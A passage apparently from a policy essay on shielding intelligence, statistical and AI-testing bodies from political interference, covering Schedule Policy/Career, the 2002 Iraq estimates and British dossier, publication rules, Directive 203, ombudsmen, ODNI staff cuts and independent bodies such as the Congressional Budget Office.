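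The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is the main exception so far. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted five to four to let Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook keep her job while her case continues. The Congressional Research Service explains that the Court upheld the governors' protection because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". That tradition goes back to the national banks of the early republic, and a testing body founded in 2023 has no comparable history.

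Congress can also require Senate confirmation, as it does for the labor statistics commissioner, and the Senate can decline to confirm a nominee it considers unqualified. For a body with several members, the Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum or a supermajority vote. If four of five members had to approve a finding, three of the president's appointees could not issue one on their own. But two could block an unwelcome finding, so such rules suit a regulator better than an assessment body.

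### Career posts the president can reclassify

Most assessors are civil servants who rank well below a commissioner, and the law normally gives them notice of dismissal and a right to appeal. In October 2020 President Trump created Schedule F, a job category that removed those rights from career staff who influence policy. President Biden revoked it in 2021, and Trump revived it in January 2025 as Schedule Policy/Career. OPM (2026) published the final rule in February, and it took effect on 9 March.

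The president then named the posts in his order of 3 June. *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar 2026) counts about 8,000 employees in more than 4,800 positions, far below the government's first estimate of 50,000. OPM's director says that 97% of the positions are at or above the top grade of the ordinary federal pay scale. Holders keep their jobs, and according to the order, agencies will fill the posts on merit. But holders lose the usual procedures and appeals, and can no longer take a complaint of retaliation to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent federal agency that protects whistleblowers. OPM (2026) announced that the employing agencies will enforce the ban on retaliation themselves, so an assessor who thinks he lost his job over a finding would have to complain to the agency that dismissed him.

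The order also directs agencies to set aside a separate bonus pool for these employees. This could reward good work but, going by Prendergast's model of yes-men, managers who cannot check a judgment against the truth may pay the most to employees who agree with them. These employees can now lose their jobs as well as their bonuses.

The June list mostly leaves out technical assessors. The White House lists four position descriptions for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, all for policy advisers. The institute is the parent of CAISI, whose leadership has changed since 2025. At the Economic Research Service, which produces agricultural statistics, the White House lists a chief of staff. But Bednar found epidemiologists and health scientists from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on the list, and it is unclear what policy they make. He warns that a job title on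 the list does not mean that everyone with that title has moved. He also suspects that the government began with senior staff because including them is easier to defend in court, and that it will add others later.

There is some evidence that it already has. The Partnership for Public Service's *Undermining independence and eroding transparency* identifies 137 job advertisements, as of 12 August 2026, whose new hires may or will fall under the schedule. They include entry-level jobs and jobs that involve auditing. The Partnership campaigns for a stronger civil service, and "may or will" leaves some doubt about individual posts, but it has published the list for others to check. It found no requirement for agencies to report further reclassifications in a standard form, so outsiders may not notice when an agency moves posts in a statistics or testing office into the schedule.

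Unions and other groups have challenged the schedule in court. They argue, among other things, that the government took away employees' job protection without a hearing, and that supervisors of budgets and personnel do not make policy. The administration has also dismissed some career staff without using the schedule, claiming that the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution allow this. In June, Wagner (2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*) reported that all the judges of a federal appeals court would hear a challenge to these dismissals. In late October, Judge Jesse Furman rejected the Article II argument in a separate case in New York, writing that accepting it would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system" (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*). If higher courts disagree with him, the president will be able to dismiss assessors without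 first reclassifying their posts.

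## Control over what is published

Even when assessors keep their jobs and reach a sound conclusion, the public can still be misinformed, because someone else usually decides what is published. Whoever decides can cut the caveats, declassify only the parts that suit them, delay publication until after a vote, or publish nothing.

### Two versions of the Iraq estimate

In early October 2002 the CIA issued a secret National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons and, three days later, a public white paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). The white paper appeared a week before Congress voted on the use of force. The government released the estimate's main conclusions in July 2003 as *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002). Many sentences are nearly identical in both documents, so the differences are easy to find.

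| Subject | Secret estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons programmes | "We judge that Iraq has continued" them | "Iraq has continued" them |
| Chemical stockpile | Probably 100 to 500 metric tons, but "little specific information" | Probably "a few hundred" tons in the summary and 100 to 500 in the discussion, without the caveat |
| Aluminium tubes | Most agencies think they are for centrifuges; the Energy and State departments disagree | Most specialists think so; "some" think they are for conventional weapons |
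| Drones | Probably for biological agents; Air Force intelligence disagrees | "Most analysts" think they are probably for biological agents |
| Means of biological attack | Bombs, missiles, sprayers, covert operatives | The same, "including potentially against the US Homeland" |
| Confidence | A list of levels, low on when Saddam Hussein would use his weapons | No list |

The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) counts five key findings that lost the words "we judge" or "we assess" in the white paper. It overstates one example by quoting the white paper's sentence on renewed chemical production without its ending, which lists the agents Iraq was "probably" making. The full sentence therefore kept some doubt about which agents Iraq was producing, but none about whether it was producing any.

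The white paper also changed the estimate's broadest caveat, which was that analysts lacked specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's programmes. Its discussion section attributes the gap to Iraqi concealment and describes the information as "yet to be uncovered", which presumes that there was something to uncover.

The white paper weakened the dissents more than anything else. Readers told that "some" specialists disagreed would probably imagine a few individuals, and could not have known that the doubters about the tubes included the Energy Department's centrifuge experts. But not every change made Iraq look worse. Carnegie notes that the white paper also left out the judgment that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents, which someone writing purely to alarm would have kept.

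The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reports that in 2004 the Senate's intelligence committee concluded that the agencies had misrepresented their judgments to the public by removing the caveats. But the white paper may never have contained some of them. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, points to a draft from July 2002, well before the estimate existed. The draft, the National Intelligence Council's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), already states without qualification that Iraq has chemical and biological stockpiles. The archive thinks the publicity campaign came first and the analysis conformed to it. The date alone does not prove this, since analysts may already have believed in the stockpiles. Officials may also have simply updated an old draft with sentences from the estimate and omitted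 the caveats, which would still have misled readers.

### What one senator got by asking

The white paper also omitted the analysts' judgments about when Saddam would use his weapons. Senator Bob Graham, who chaired the intelligence committee, knew about these judgments and wrote to the CIA on 4 October. Three days later, *Letter to Senator Graham from CIA Director George J. Tenet* (Tenet, 2002) released the judgment that Iraq appeared for now to be stopping short of terrorist attacks on the United States, but left out the estimate's explanation that Iraq feared giving Washington a stronger cause for war.

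Tenet also released part of a closed hearing in which a senior intelligence witness had told senators that Saddam was unlikely to start an attack with such weapons in the foreseeable future, but that the chance of his using them if the United States attacked first was "pretty high". The same letter contained material that helped the administration, including "solid reporting" of senior contacts between Iraq and al-Qaeda over a decade, though Tenet warned that the sources varied in reliability.

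Senators could therefore quote the judgment most relevant to their vote only because one of them had already read it and asked for its release. The assessors can rarely correct a misleading account. Pillar explains that officials mislead mostly through selection and emphasis, and seldom by stating something false. An intelligence agency can confirm each fact, but it is not authorised to dispute publicly what the president implies by it, and doing so would make the agency appear to have a policy of its own.

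### Britain's September dossier

The British government published its dossier on Iraq's weapons on 24 September 2002, the day Parliament met to debate them. The dossier drew on secret assessments by the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), the senior officials who agree intelligence judgments for ministers. The Iraq Inquiry (2016), an official investigation led by Sir John Chilcot, found that the government had postponed an earlier paper in March, after the Foreign Secretary received advice that the evidence would not convince the public of an imminent threat. By September, the government wanted a dossier that Parliament would see as the JIC's work, because the committee's name carried authority.

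The dossier is best known for its claim that Iraq could deploy chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. The JIC's assessment of 9 September had referred to munitions that could be with military units and ready to fire in 20 to 45 minutes. According to the Arms Control Association, Sir Richard Dearlove, head of the Secret Intelligence Service, later said that the dossier should have made clearer that this meant short-range battlefield weapons. In the debate, the leader of the opposition repeated the 45-minute claim and argued that Iraq had the means to threaten Britain. The Iraq Inquiry records that the government eventually conceded that its presentation of the claim had "allowed speculation as to its exact meaning".

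The published dossier also omitted a condition much like the one Graham had to ask for. A draft had stated that Saddam would use these weapons only when "under threat". Jonathan Powell, Prime Minister Tony Blair's chief of staff, emailed the JIC's chairman, John Scarlett, asking him to redraft the passage because it supported the argument that Saddam was dangerous only if attacked. Scarlett removed the condition. He testified that the email had only made him look at the passage again, and that recent intelligence justified the change. He may have been right about the intelligence, but Powell had objected to how opponents would use the sentence.

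Blair went further than the dossier. In his foreword he wrote that he believed the intelligence had "established beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. He told Parliament that the intelligence was "extensive, detailed and authoritative", although in March the JIC had called it "sporadic and patchy". A draft of his speech had only "extensive and detailed", and the Iraq Inquiry could not establish who added "authoritative". He also told Parliament that Saddam had "bought or attempted to buy" items of possible use in a nuclear programme, but the dossier mentioned only attempts.

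### Who owned the words

Three British inquiries examined the dossier, and none found that anyone had falsified intelligence. Lord Hutton, a judge, came closest to describing anticipatory compliance. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, writing for the British Academy, Hutton thought suggestions from the prime minister's staff might have "subconsciously influenced" Scarlett's wording, but he did not establish that they had.

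Lord Butler's committee, also reporting in 2004, concentrated on what the dossier's readers could know. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Butler called it a serious weakness that the dossier did not make the JIC's warnings about thin intelligence clear enough. He also thought it was a mistake to announce that the JIC was the author, because the JIC's name led people to rely on the intelligence more than it justified.

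Chilcot's inquiry found no evidence that the prime minister's office had improperly influenced the text, but it criticized the JIC for not correcting the foreword. Blair's staff had sent the foreword to Scarlett and expected the committee to raise any concerns. Readers were unlikely to notice that the foreword gave Blair's opinion and the rest gave the JIC's. Experts in the Defence Intelligence Staff had questioned in writing how certain some judgments sounded, but the inquiry found no evidence that the JIC's other members knew of these written reservations.

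Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) controlled the main text, as many reformers would recommend, but the public still got an overconfident document. The committee's reputation also gave credibility to a minister's argument printed in front of that text. Its members were senior officials, and the people who knew most about chemical weapons worked several levels below them. After Butler reported, the government promised to separate its own case from the JIC's assessment in any future publication.

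### What readers can infer from silence

A government that publishes nothing avoids these arguments over wording. Whether it gains from silence depends on what readers know.

Suppose readers know that a body has graded a model's danger from 1 (safest) to 5, with each grade equally likely. The executive can withhold the grade but cannot fake it. If it always stayed silent, readers would assume the average, 3, so an executive with a 1 or a 2 does better to publish. Readers would then take silence to mean a 3, 4 or 5, which average 4, so an executive with a 3 will publish too. That leaves 4 and 5, so an executive with a 4 also publishes, and readers can conclude that a silent executive has a 5. This process, which economists call unravelling, makes withholding pointless, but only if readers know that the report exists and follow this reasoning.

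Withholding an adverse report benefits the executive when readers are unsure whether a report exists. Suppose 20% of models are dangerous, the body tests 60% of dangerous models and 60% of safe ones, and every report is accurate. Out of 1,000 models, the body tests 600 and finds 120 dangerous and 480 safe. The executive publishes the 480 clear reports and withholds the 120 adverse ones. Readers then see no report for 520 models, which are the 120 that failed and the 400 that nobody tested. Of those 400, 80 are dangerous, so 200 of the 520 models without a published report are dangerous, or 38.5%.

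If r is the share of models with a report, the chance of danger after silence is

0.2 / [0.2 + 0.8(1 − r)].

| Share of models with a report | Danger after silence |
|---|---|
| None | 20.0% |
| 30% | 26.3% |
| 60% | 38.5% |
| 90% | 71.4% |
| All | 100.0% |

In the 60% case, the executive knows that 120 models are dangerous, but careful readers put the chance for each at 38.5%. Readers who have never heard of the testing programme will leave it at 20%. Careful readers also suspect the 400 untested models more than they should, which harms the makers of the safe ones. A public register of every test, with the date it began, would prevent most of these misjudgements. Readers could then distinguish untested models from tested models with no published result, and would conclude that the tested ones had failed.

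If the executive instead withholds all reports, good and bad, readers learn nothing about a model from the absence of its report, and their estimate of the chance that it is dangerous stays at 20%. Members of Congress could see that CAISI had stopped publishing in 2026, but the halt gave them no reason to suspect one model more than another. A government that wants to hide a single bad result may therefore prefer to stop all publication. However, readers should raise their estimate above 20% if they think bad results prompted the halt.

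Such a halt can keep a government from getting models approved. In the earlier example, a legislature would accept a model for government use only if the chance of danger was below 6%. It would still accept 480 models under selective withholding, but none under a halt. A government that needs to reassure a sceptical legislature therefore has reason to keep publishing, while one that can use the models without anybody's approval loses much less by stopping.

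### Release dates fixed in advance

Official statisticians have dealt with much of this problem by taking publication decisions away from policy officials. In the United States, the rules grew out of a dispute in 1971, when critics accused the Nixon administration of mischaracterizing unemployment figures as they came out. According to the Office of Management and Budget's *Statistical Policy Directive 4*, Congress began monthly hearings on the unemployment rate, and the budget office issued Statistical Policy Directive No. 3. For major series such as gross domestic product, that directive governs the release of data, early access to it, public announcement of changes in method, and regular evaluation of accuracy, according to BEA's *Principal Economic Indicators*.

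Under these rules, an agency announces its release dates well ahead, and its own staff issue the figures without a policy official editing them. Because the dates are public, people notice when a report is missing. Advance notice of new methods also makes it harder to distort results by changing categories, as happened in Vietnam when the American command's change made enemy forces look smaller. Because release dates were fixed, the public had already seen the jobs figures when the president dismissed the labor statistics commissioner in 2025.

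American officials still see the figures before release. According to OMB Watch's *OIRA Issues New Standards for Disseminating Statistical Information*, the 1985 version of Statistical Policy Directive No. 3 allows this mainly to inform the president and other policy officials. Executive branch employees must also wait after a release before commenting publicly, so that the figures first appear without political commentary. The Office of Management and Budget's *Update of Statistical Policy Directive No. 3* (2024) changed when they can comment.

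Britain went further in July 2017, when the National Statistician, John Pullinger, ended early access to figures from the Office for National Statistics. Ministers and selected officials had been able to see them up to 24 hours before everyone else, and Pullinger judged that the damage to public trust outweighed the benefits. Government departments that produce their own statistics could continue to give ministers early access. A minister who cannot change a figure can still use a day's notice to prepare an explanation or time a more positive announcement, and giving more people early access makes leaks to traders more likely.

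Fixed publication dates suit monthly figures because statisticians know how long the work takes. An intelligence estimate or a test of an unfamiliar AI model may take longer than expected. The body can still commit to a date on which it will publish either the result or a notice that the work is unfinished. Repeated notices would look suspicious, but outsiders could at least see the delay and ask about it.

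### Secrets that need protecting

Tenet had a serious reason for secrecy. He told Graham that the CIA had to protect its sources and methods, and that it did not want to give Saddam a blueprint of its "capabilities and shortcomings". Caveats are often the most sensitive part of a report, because an enemy who reads that analysts know little about his chemical stockpile learns that his concealment is working. Even an honest censor may therefore produce an overconfident text by cutting the doubts and keeping the conclusions. Testing bodies have similar worries, since a published security flaw can help attackers until someone fixes it, and a detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could serve as instructions.

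These reasons are real, but officials also apply them too broadly. When the National Security Archive requested the Iraq estimate, the CIA sent 93 pages, of which 14 contained text. The government had already released all of that text except the title pages and lists of names. The National Security Archive's *CIA Whites Out Controversial Estimate on Iraq Weapons* (2004) adds that, according to press accounts, the CIA at first wanted to black out about half of the Senate committee's report and settled for 16% after a month of argument. If those accounts are right, the agency could accept the release of most of what it had first wanted to withhold.

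A body can publish its verdict and keep its evidence secret if it separates the two from the start. Before beginning work, it can adopt a short standard form for recording the verdict, the level of confidence, and who dissents on what, then publish only the completed form. For Iraq's aluminium tubes, the form could have recorded the majority view and the Energy Department's dissent without revealing a source. The US government published both in July 2003, although by then it no longer had to worry about what Saddam would learn. The form does reveal some gaps in knowledge, so a government facing an active enemy might publish the dissents but withhold some confidence levels.

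For a security flaw, the assessment body can announce at once that a model failed, but withhold the method until the developer has fixed the flaw or a deadline passes. Nobody can extend that deadline privately. If the announcement itself would prompt attackers to look for the flaw, the body can delay that too, for a shorter fixed period. A method for making a pathogen may never be safe to publish, but the body can still report that a model failed the biological weapons test, because that result doesn't help a reader make one.

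Someone outside the executive should also compare the secret and public versions. The Iraq Inquiry suggested that a body such as Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee examine the underlying assessment after a government has used it publicly to support a policy. In 2002 a check before publication would have been more useful, because the war began six months after publication. The reviewers would need to see the full report and be free to say publicly that the summary is misleading, even if they could not explain why.

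If even the verdict must stay secret for a time, the body can publish a digital fingerprint of the report, a short string of characters calculated from its text. Changing a single letter of the text produces a different string. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, but when the government releases the full report, readers can repeat the calculation and confirm that nobody has rewritten it. This does not protect against officials who slant the report before the body calculates the fingerprint.

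## Reforms inside the intelligence services

Rules about publication protect a finding only if the assessors reached it honestly. After the Iraq war, reformers in Washington and London also tried to protect the analysts' work, with rules for how intelligence services draft, review and debate assessments.

### What Congress required in 2004

In December 2004 Congress passed the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act*, which created a Director of National Intelligence to lead all the intelligence agencies and an office, ODNI, to support the director.

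The act requires the director to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is timely, objective, based on all available sources and independent of political considerations. This reviewer may oversee analysis in general but may not help produce any particular report, so he never reviews his own work. Each year he picks some subjects and checks whether the finished reports on them describe their sources properly, state uncertainties and separate intelligence from assumptions. These checks target the false certainty that Rovner found in estimates written under political pressure. However, the reviewer sees a report only after it is finished, and the act lets him recommend improvements but not withdraw the report.

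The director must also set up a process for alternative analysis, often called red-teaming, in which analysts counter shared assumptions by testing a report's information and conclusions against other explanations. Agencies have to do this only "as appropriate", however, so a director can exempt conclusions he likes and order repeated challenges to those he dislikes. The act also has no rule about who sits on the red team, and the selection of members was the main weakness of Team B.

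Congress has since given up some of its access to the results. It originally received a yearly report on the reviews, but according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity* (2004), it replaced the report with a briefing in 2019 and abolished the briefing in December 2025. The law that ended the briefing also added a yearly survey of intelligence staff about objectivity. A survey can reveal pressure that isn't visible in a finished intelligence report and that nobody complained about. But the new provision doesn't require the director to publish the survey results or send them to Congress.

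### Directive 203 and its words for probability

The detailed rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which replaced a version from 2007. It repeats the act's demands and adds nine rules of "tradecraft", or working method. Several of them address kinds of pressure described earlier:

- Analysts must explain why they are uncertain, which makes it harder to drop caveats.
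- They must state how a major judgment differs from earlier ones, which makes it harder to change a conclusion quietly.
- They must consider plausible alternatives.
- They must not avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong. Huizenga had described analysts doing much the same to avoid trouble with policymakers.

An agency can follow these rules and still mislead. The 1967 estimate of enemy strength in Vietnam, for example, mentioned that it used new categories, so it might have satisfied the rule about explaining changes.

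The directive also gives fixed meanings to words for probability:

| Permitted words | Chance |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% |

A manager who changes "likely" to "very likely" is claiming a chance of at least 80%, and the analyst can ask what evidence supports it. The scale also lets a reviewer check an agency's record. Suppose the agency called 100 events likely and only 40 happened. If the events were independent and each had a 55% chance, 40 or fewer would happen about once in 500 cases. If only 8 of 20 events happened, the rate would be the same, but chance alone would produce a result that poor about once in eight cases. A reviewer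 therefore needs many judgments of the same kind to detect a bias.

The ranges are wide enough that an analyst who lowers his estimate from 78% to 57% to please his superiors can still write "likely". Analysts may also ignore the scale. In The Cipher Brief, someone who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used the directive's framework, and calls it "restrictive and cumbersome". Part of this complaint is about having to write percentages, which the directive does not require. But the writer also points out that some of the best analysis reaches officials by email or phone. Reviewers of finished reports never see those exchanges, and an analyst under pressure can easily soften a judgment in them.

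### Recorded dissents

Directive 203 requires agencies to tell readers about significant differences between their judgments, a practice much older than the directive. The State Department's intelligence bureau could dissent from the nuclear judgment in the 2002 Iraq estimate because its analysts worked for the Secretary of State. The CIA's director, who issued the estimate, could not order them to agree.

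Recorded dissents make it harder to alter a joint finding, because officials have to win over every agency to avoid one. Suppose five agencies take part and each has a 70% chance of giving in to pressure. If they decide independently, the chance that none dissents is 0.7⁵, or 17%. If a round of dismissals raises each agency's chance of giving in to 95%, the chance of no dissent rises to 77%. Agencies that answer to the same president will tend to give in together, so the real chance of no dissent is higher in both cases.

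A dissent helps only people allowed to read it, and it does not protect against a mistake that every agency makes. Both limits mattered in 2002, when the public white paper played down the dissents and no agency disputed the claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

### Ombudsmen and whistleblowers

The 2004 act also requires the director to name someone in ODNI to hear analysts' complaints of bias or politicization. This ombudsman can advise analysts, arbitrate, recommend changes and open an inquiry. Analysts at other agencies must try their own agency's procedures first, unless they think those would not keep the complaint confidential.

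The ombudsman is a remedy for pressure too subtle to show in a finished report because, unlike a reviewer of those reports, he can read emails and compare drafts. His place in the hierarchy is a weakness. Barry Zulauf, who held the post from 2018, writes in *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis* that the director appointed him directly. Under a later amendment to Directive 203, the ombudsman may hold no other job in ODNI and must operate independently, but he reports to the deputy director for mission integration. That deputy also directs how agencies apply the standards, so an analyst who objects to the deputy's conduct has to complain to one of the deputy's subordinates.

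Federal law has required the CIA to have its own ombudsman's office since December 2020. The CIA's director chooses the ombudsman from current or former senior officers, according to the U.S. Code's *Office of the Ombudsman for Analytic Objectivity* (2020). The ombudsman surveys staff every year and takes complaints. According to the text on CustomsMobile, a website that reprints federal law, the ombudsman also rules on each complaint in writing, recommends a remedy, and continuously monitors changes of view on subjects with a high risk of politicization. This last duty is unusual because it doesn't depend on a complaint, so it could catch anticipatory compliance.

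Since 2022 the law has also required yearly training for analysts in how to report politicization, and a yearly report to Congress on the complaints ombudsmen receive. Both requirements expire in December 2027 unless Congress renews them.

An analyst who distrusts the ombudsman can go to an inspector general under a 1998 whistleblower law. If the inspector general finds the complaint credible and urgent, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to Congress. The law excludes differences of opinion about public policy, and a manager accused of slanting a report can usually argue that he merely had a different opinion. In 2019 the intelligence agencies' inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent. The acting Director of National Intelligence held it back for weeks on legal advice before Congress obtained it.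 Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April.

### Britain after the Butler review

In July 2004 Lord Butler's committee recommended that the chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) be someone who had dealt with ministers at a very senior level and was demonstrably beyond influence, and therefore probably in his last post. An official who wants no further promotion has less reason to please the people who decide promotions. Two months earlier, the government had chosen John Scarlett, who chaired the JIC when it prepared the September dossier, as the next head of the Secret Intelligence Service.

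The government accepted Butler's conclusions but followed this one unevenly. The next chair, the diplomat William Ehrman, left after about a year and became ambassador to China. His successor, Sir Richard Mottram, fitted the description much better because he had already run several departments and would retire from the civil service in 2007. The recommendation never became law, so each government can decide how closely to follow it.

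Butler's committee also wanted the government to consider making analysis a specialism with its own career structure. The government responded by creating a professional head of intelligence analysis in the Cabinet Office, separate from the managers who approve analysts' drafts. This office promotes common methods and training across departments, and has issued a British scale of probability words. An analyst who resists a bad edit can now cite a professional standard. But most analysts still work for other departments, whose managers decide their promotions.

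### Russia and China in the 2020 election

American agencies spent 2020 assessing how Russia and China might interfere in that year's presidential election. Five days before the vote, the leaders of the Senate's intelligence committee asked Zulauf to review whether this work had been politicized. He had already begun, because ombudsmen at three agencies had brought him complaints. He replied on 6 January 2021 that it had been politicized from both above and below.

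ODNI officials supplied talking points on foreign interference for a March 2020 briefing, and analysts thought these seriously misrepresented their views. Zulauf could not find anyone who admitted to writing them. In May, Richard Grenell, the acting director, delayed a memorandum for weeks, and Zulauf thought the edits to it looked politically motivated. Russia analysts complained that managers were slow to pass on their work because it was unwelcome. John Ratcliffe, who succeeded Grenell, insisted on adding material about China to an August assessment, although he knew that analysts disagreed. He told Zulauf that the intelligence supported his view.

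Some China analysts were reluctant to let their work go forward because they disliked the administration's policies and didn't want to support them. When two National Intelligence Council officers wrote a memorandum giving an alternative view of China's activities, CIA managers pressed council staff to withdraw their support for it. Some of those staff were on loan from the CIA and would eventually have to return there. ODNI and the council still made sure the memorandum came out.

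Some of the uneven treatment came from inconsistent definitions rather than political motives. The agencies had written definitions of Russian "influence" and "interference" in 2017, but had no equivalent for China. Analysts working on Russia and those working on China used the terms differently, so policymakers saw similar activities described with different levels of confidence and asked why. Managers then edited the reports to make them more consistent and sometimes more palatable, often without explaining the changes to the analysts, who suspected political motives. Zulauf thought that memories of Iraq had made analysts quicker to see political pressure, and that some had lost their objectivity in resisting it.

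ODNI's reviewers had also checked that year's finished reports against Directive 203 and found no sign of politicization, but Zulauf found it in the emails and interviews. A review of finished reports can miss pressure that an inquiry into the drafting would catch, so a clean review is not evidence that nobody interfered.

Zulauf's inquiry also had limits. He did not interview Grenell, who had already left ODNI, and no ODNI official told him that anyone had justified an edit in openly political terms. He reported his findings two months after the election, too late to help anyone who had relied on the assessments. The findings did not settle the argument, because each side could quote the parts that supported it. The Washington Times (2021) reported that Ratcliffe cited them to argue that more analysts shared the minority view on China than the agencies' assessment implied. AllSides' *US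 intel hid Chinese 2020 election meddling from Trump* (March 2026) relayed a claim that some analysts had not wanted "that vulgarian in the Oval Office" to use their intelligence. If the quotation is genuine, it makes their motive clearer, but Zulauf's public findings describe reluctance and disputes over definitions, which fall short of a plot to hide China's actions.

### What the rules did in the Venezuela case

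The National Intelligence Council kept the conclusion of its 2025 memorandum on Venezuela even though Director Tulsi Gabbard's acting chief of staff wanted it rewritten. The intelligence services' rules probably helped. To reverse the finding, the council would have needed the other agencies to agree or to record their dissents, and Directive 203 would have required it to explain why its judgment had changed. The memorandum also recorded the FBI's partial disagreement, so readers could see how far the doubts went. The council might have resisted without these rules, but the rules gave it reasons to refuse that were unrelated to the president's policy.

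The rules did not protect the council's two leaders, whom Gabbard dismissed a few weeks later. Directive 203 governs how analysts write and review assessments but does not cover the dismissal of their managers. The ombudsman could have examined the memorandum and recommended a remedy, but he could not have reinstated anyone, and he reported to one of Gabbard's deputies.

### The director's office in 2025 and 2026

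Gabbard also set out to shrink ODNI. CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* reports that her 2025 plan would have cut its staff from 2,000 to around 1,300. She left in June 2026, and Trump made Bill Pulte, a housing finance regulator with no national security experience, acting director and ordered him to cut further. The 2004 act requires anyone nominated as director to have "extensive national security expertise", but Trump had not nominated Pulte for the permanent post.

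Within days Pulte dismissed six people and sent 45 career officers back to the agencies that had lent them. *Trump’s acting chief of national intelligence fires 6 political appointees* (Lillis, Cohen and Holmes, 2026) describes all six as Gabbard's appointees, while CBS News counts career staff among them. In early July dozens more officials received dismissal notices. Intelligence leaders claimed that these officials had failed to provide complete assessments, according to *Acting US director of national intelligence began to fire dozens* (Anews, 2026), which relays a report based on unnamed sources. Four former senior officials said they had never known intelligence officers to withhold information from senior leaders. If the claim was true, the officials had breached Directive 203, and ODNI already had reviewers and an ombudsman who could have investigated.

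The Spokesman-Review reported in *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* that ODNI had little more than half the staff it had when Trump took office, based on figures the administration gave Congress that summer. About 20 people had left the National Intelligence Council or lost their posts there, including the senior officers for Russia, China and Europe. The official who oversaw the council was on leave.

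The case for a smaller office was reasonable. Lawmakers had complained for years that ODNI had outgrown its purpose, and one of CBS News' sources called the first cuts thoughtful and methodical. An officer who returns to the CIA can also keep analysing Russia there. But the agencies use the council to work out a joint judgment and record who disagrees, and they cannot do either in an estimate if nobody is left to write it.

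Jay Clayton became director in August and reversed some of these changes. The Daily Beast's *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed* reports that he removed the team Gabbard had set up to declassify old intelligence files. ODNI staff thought this team had politicized intelligence, according to the Russian news agency Interfax's summary of a New York Times report. Clayton also resumed the briefings to Congress that had stopped under Gabbard, which again gave the agencies an audience outside the executive. In November he was asking some former staff to return, according to Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026). Lynch (2026), in *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings*, adds that he was focusing on those ODNI had sent back to other agencies.

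Clayton also took on policy jobs. He chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which works on AI and cybersecurity, and in late November he became acting national cyber director, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. The 2004 act keeps the Director of National Intelligence out of the Executive Office of the President, which includes the cyber director's office. Holding both posts temporarily may be lawful, but the head of the intelligence agencies is then helping to make policy on subjects those agencies assess. Kent had wanted analysts to have a separate organization to prevent this.

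The 2004 act still requires an ombudsman, and ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards* page still presented Directive 203 as current in August 2026. But the act sets no deadline for filling a vacancy in the post. The cuts may also have affected the ombudsman's superior. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function*, reported in June that a senior official had gone on leave, and the deputy to whom the ombudsman reports has traditionally overseen the council too.

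ODNI lost nearly half its staff without any amendment to the directive or the act. An official who wants to rewrite an estimate has to get past reviewers and dissents from other agencies, and an ombudsman may later read his emails, as happened after the 2020 election. None of these checks applies to replacing the people who write estimates. This freedom over staffing allowed Clayton's predecessors to make their cuts and Clayton to undo some of them, and it will allow the next director to repeat them.

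## Bodies placed beyond the executive's direct control

A president can remove the staff of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence because they work for him. Legislatures have protected some other assessors by moving them out of the departments they report on, or by giving someone other than the executive a say in who leads them.

| Body | Who appoints its leaders | Who can remove them | Source of money | Power to get data | Publication |
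|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Congressional Budget Office | Leaders of the two houses of Congress, for four years | Either house, by resolution | Congress | Departments must supply what it needs | Yearly report to the budget committees |
| US Office of Technology Assessment (1972–1995) | A board of six senators and six representatives, for up to six years | The board | Congress | Agencies had to supply data; the board could issue subpoenas | Public, unless the board had legal grounds to withhold a report |
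| UK Statistics Authority | The Crown, on ministers' advice | The Crown or ministers, on stated grounds such as unfitness | Parliament, after talks with the Treasury | Can require data from public bodies and firms | On dates announced in advance |
| UK Office for Budget Responsibility | The Chancellor, if a House of Commons committee consents | The Chancellor, with the same consent and on stated grounds | The Treasury | Right to government information | At least two forecasts a year |
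| US National Transportation Safety Board | The president, if the Senate consents, for five years | The president, for cause according to the statute | Congress | Can issue subpoenas | Public accident reports |

Only the two congressional bodies keep the executive out of appointments, removals and the choice of what to investigate. This would be hard to copy in Britain, because the government normally has a majority in the House of Commons. A cross-party committee gives some distance from ministers, but less than Congress has from a president.

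### The Congressional Budget Office

Congress set up the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974 to estimate what bills would cost and to project the federal budget. Before that, Congress depended heavily on the president's figures. According to the U.S. Code, the Speaker of the House and the Senate's president pro tempore choose the director without regard to party, after hearing from the budget committees. The director's current term ends in January 2027.

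Departments must give the director any available material he considers necessary. For the office's first 50 years, they could refuse if disclosure would break another law. Congress removed that exception in September 2024 and in return required the office to keep the material as confidential as the department does. Congress also provided that a later law can narrow this access only if it expressly refers to the provision, which makes it harder to cut off the data through an unrelated bill.

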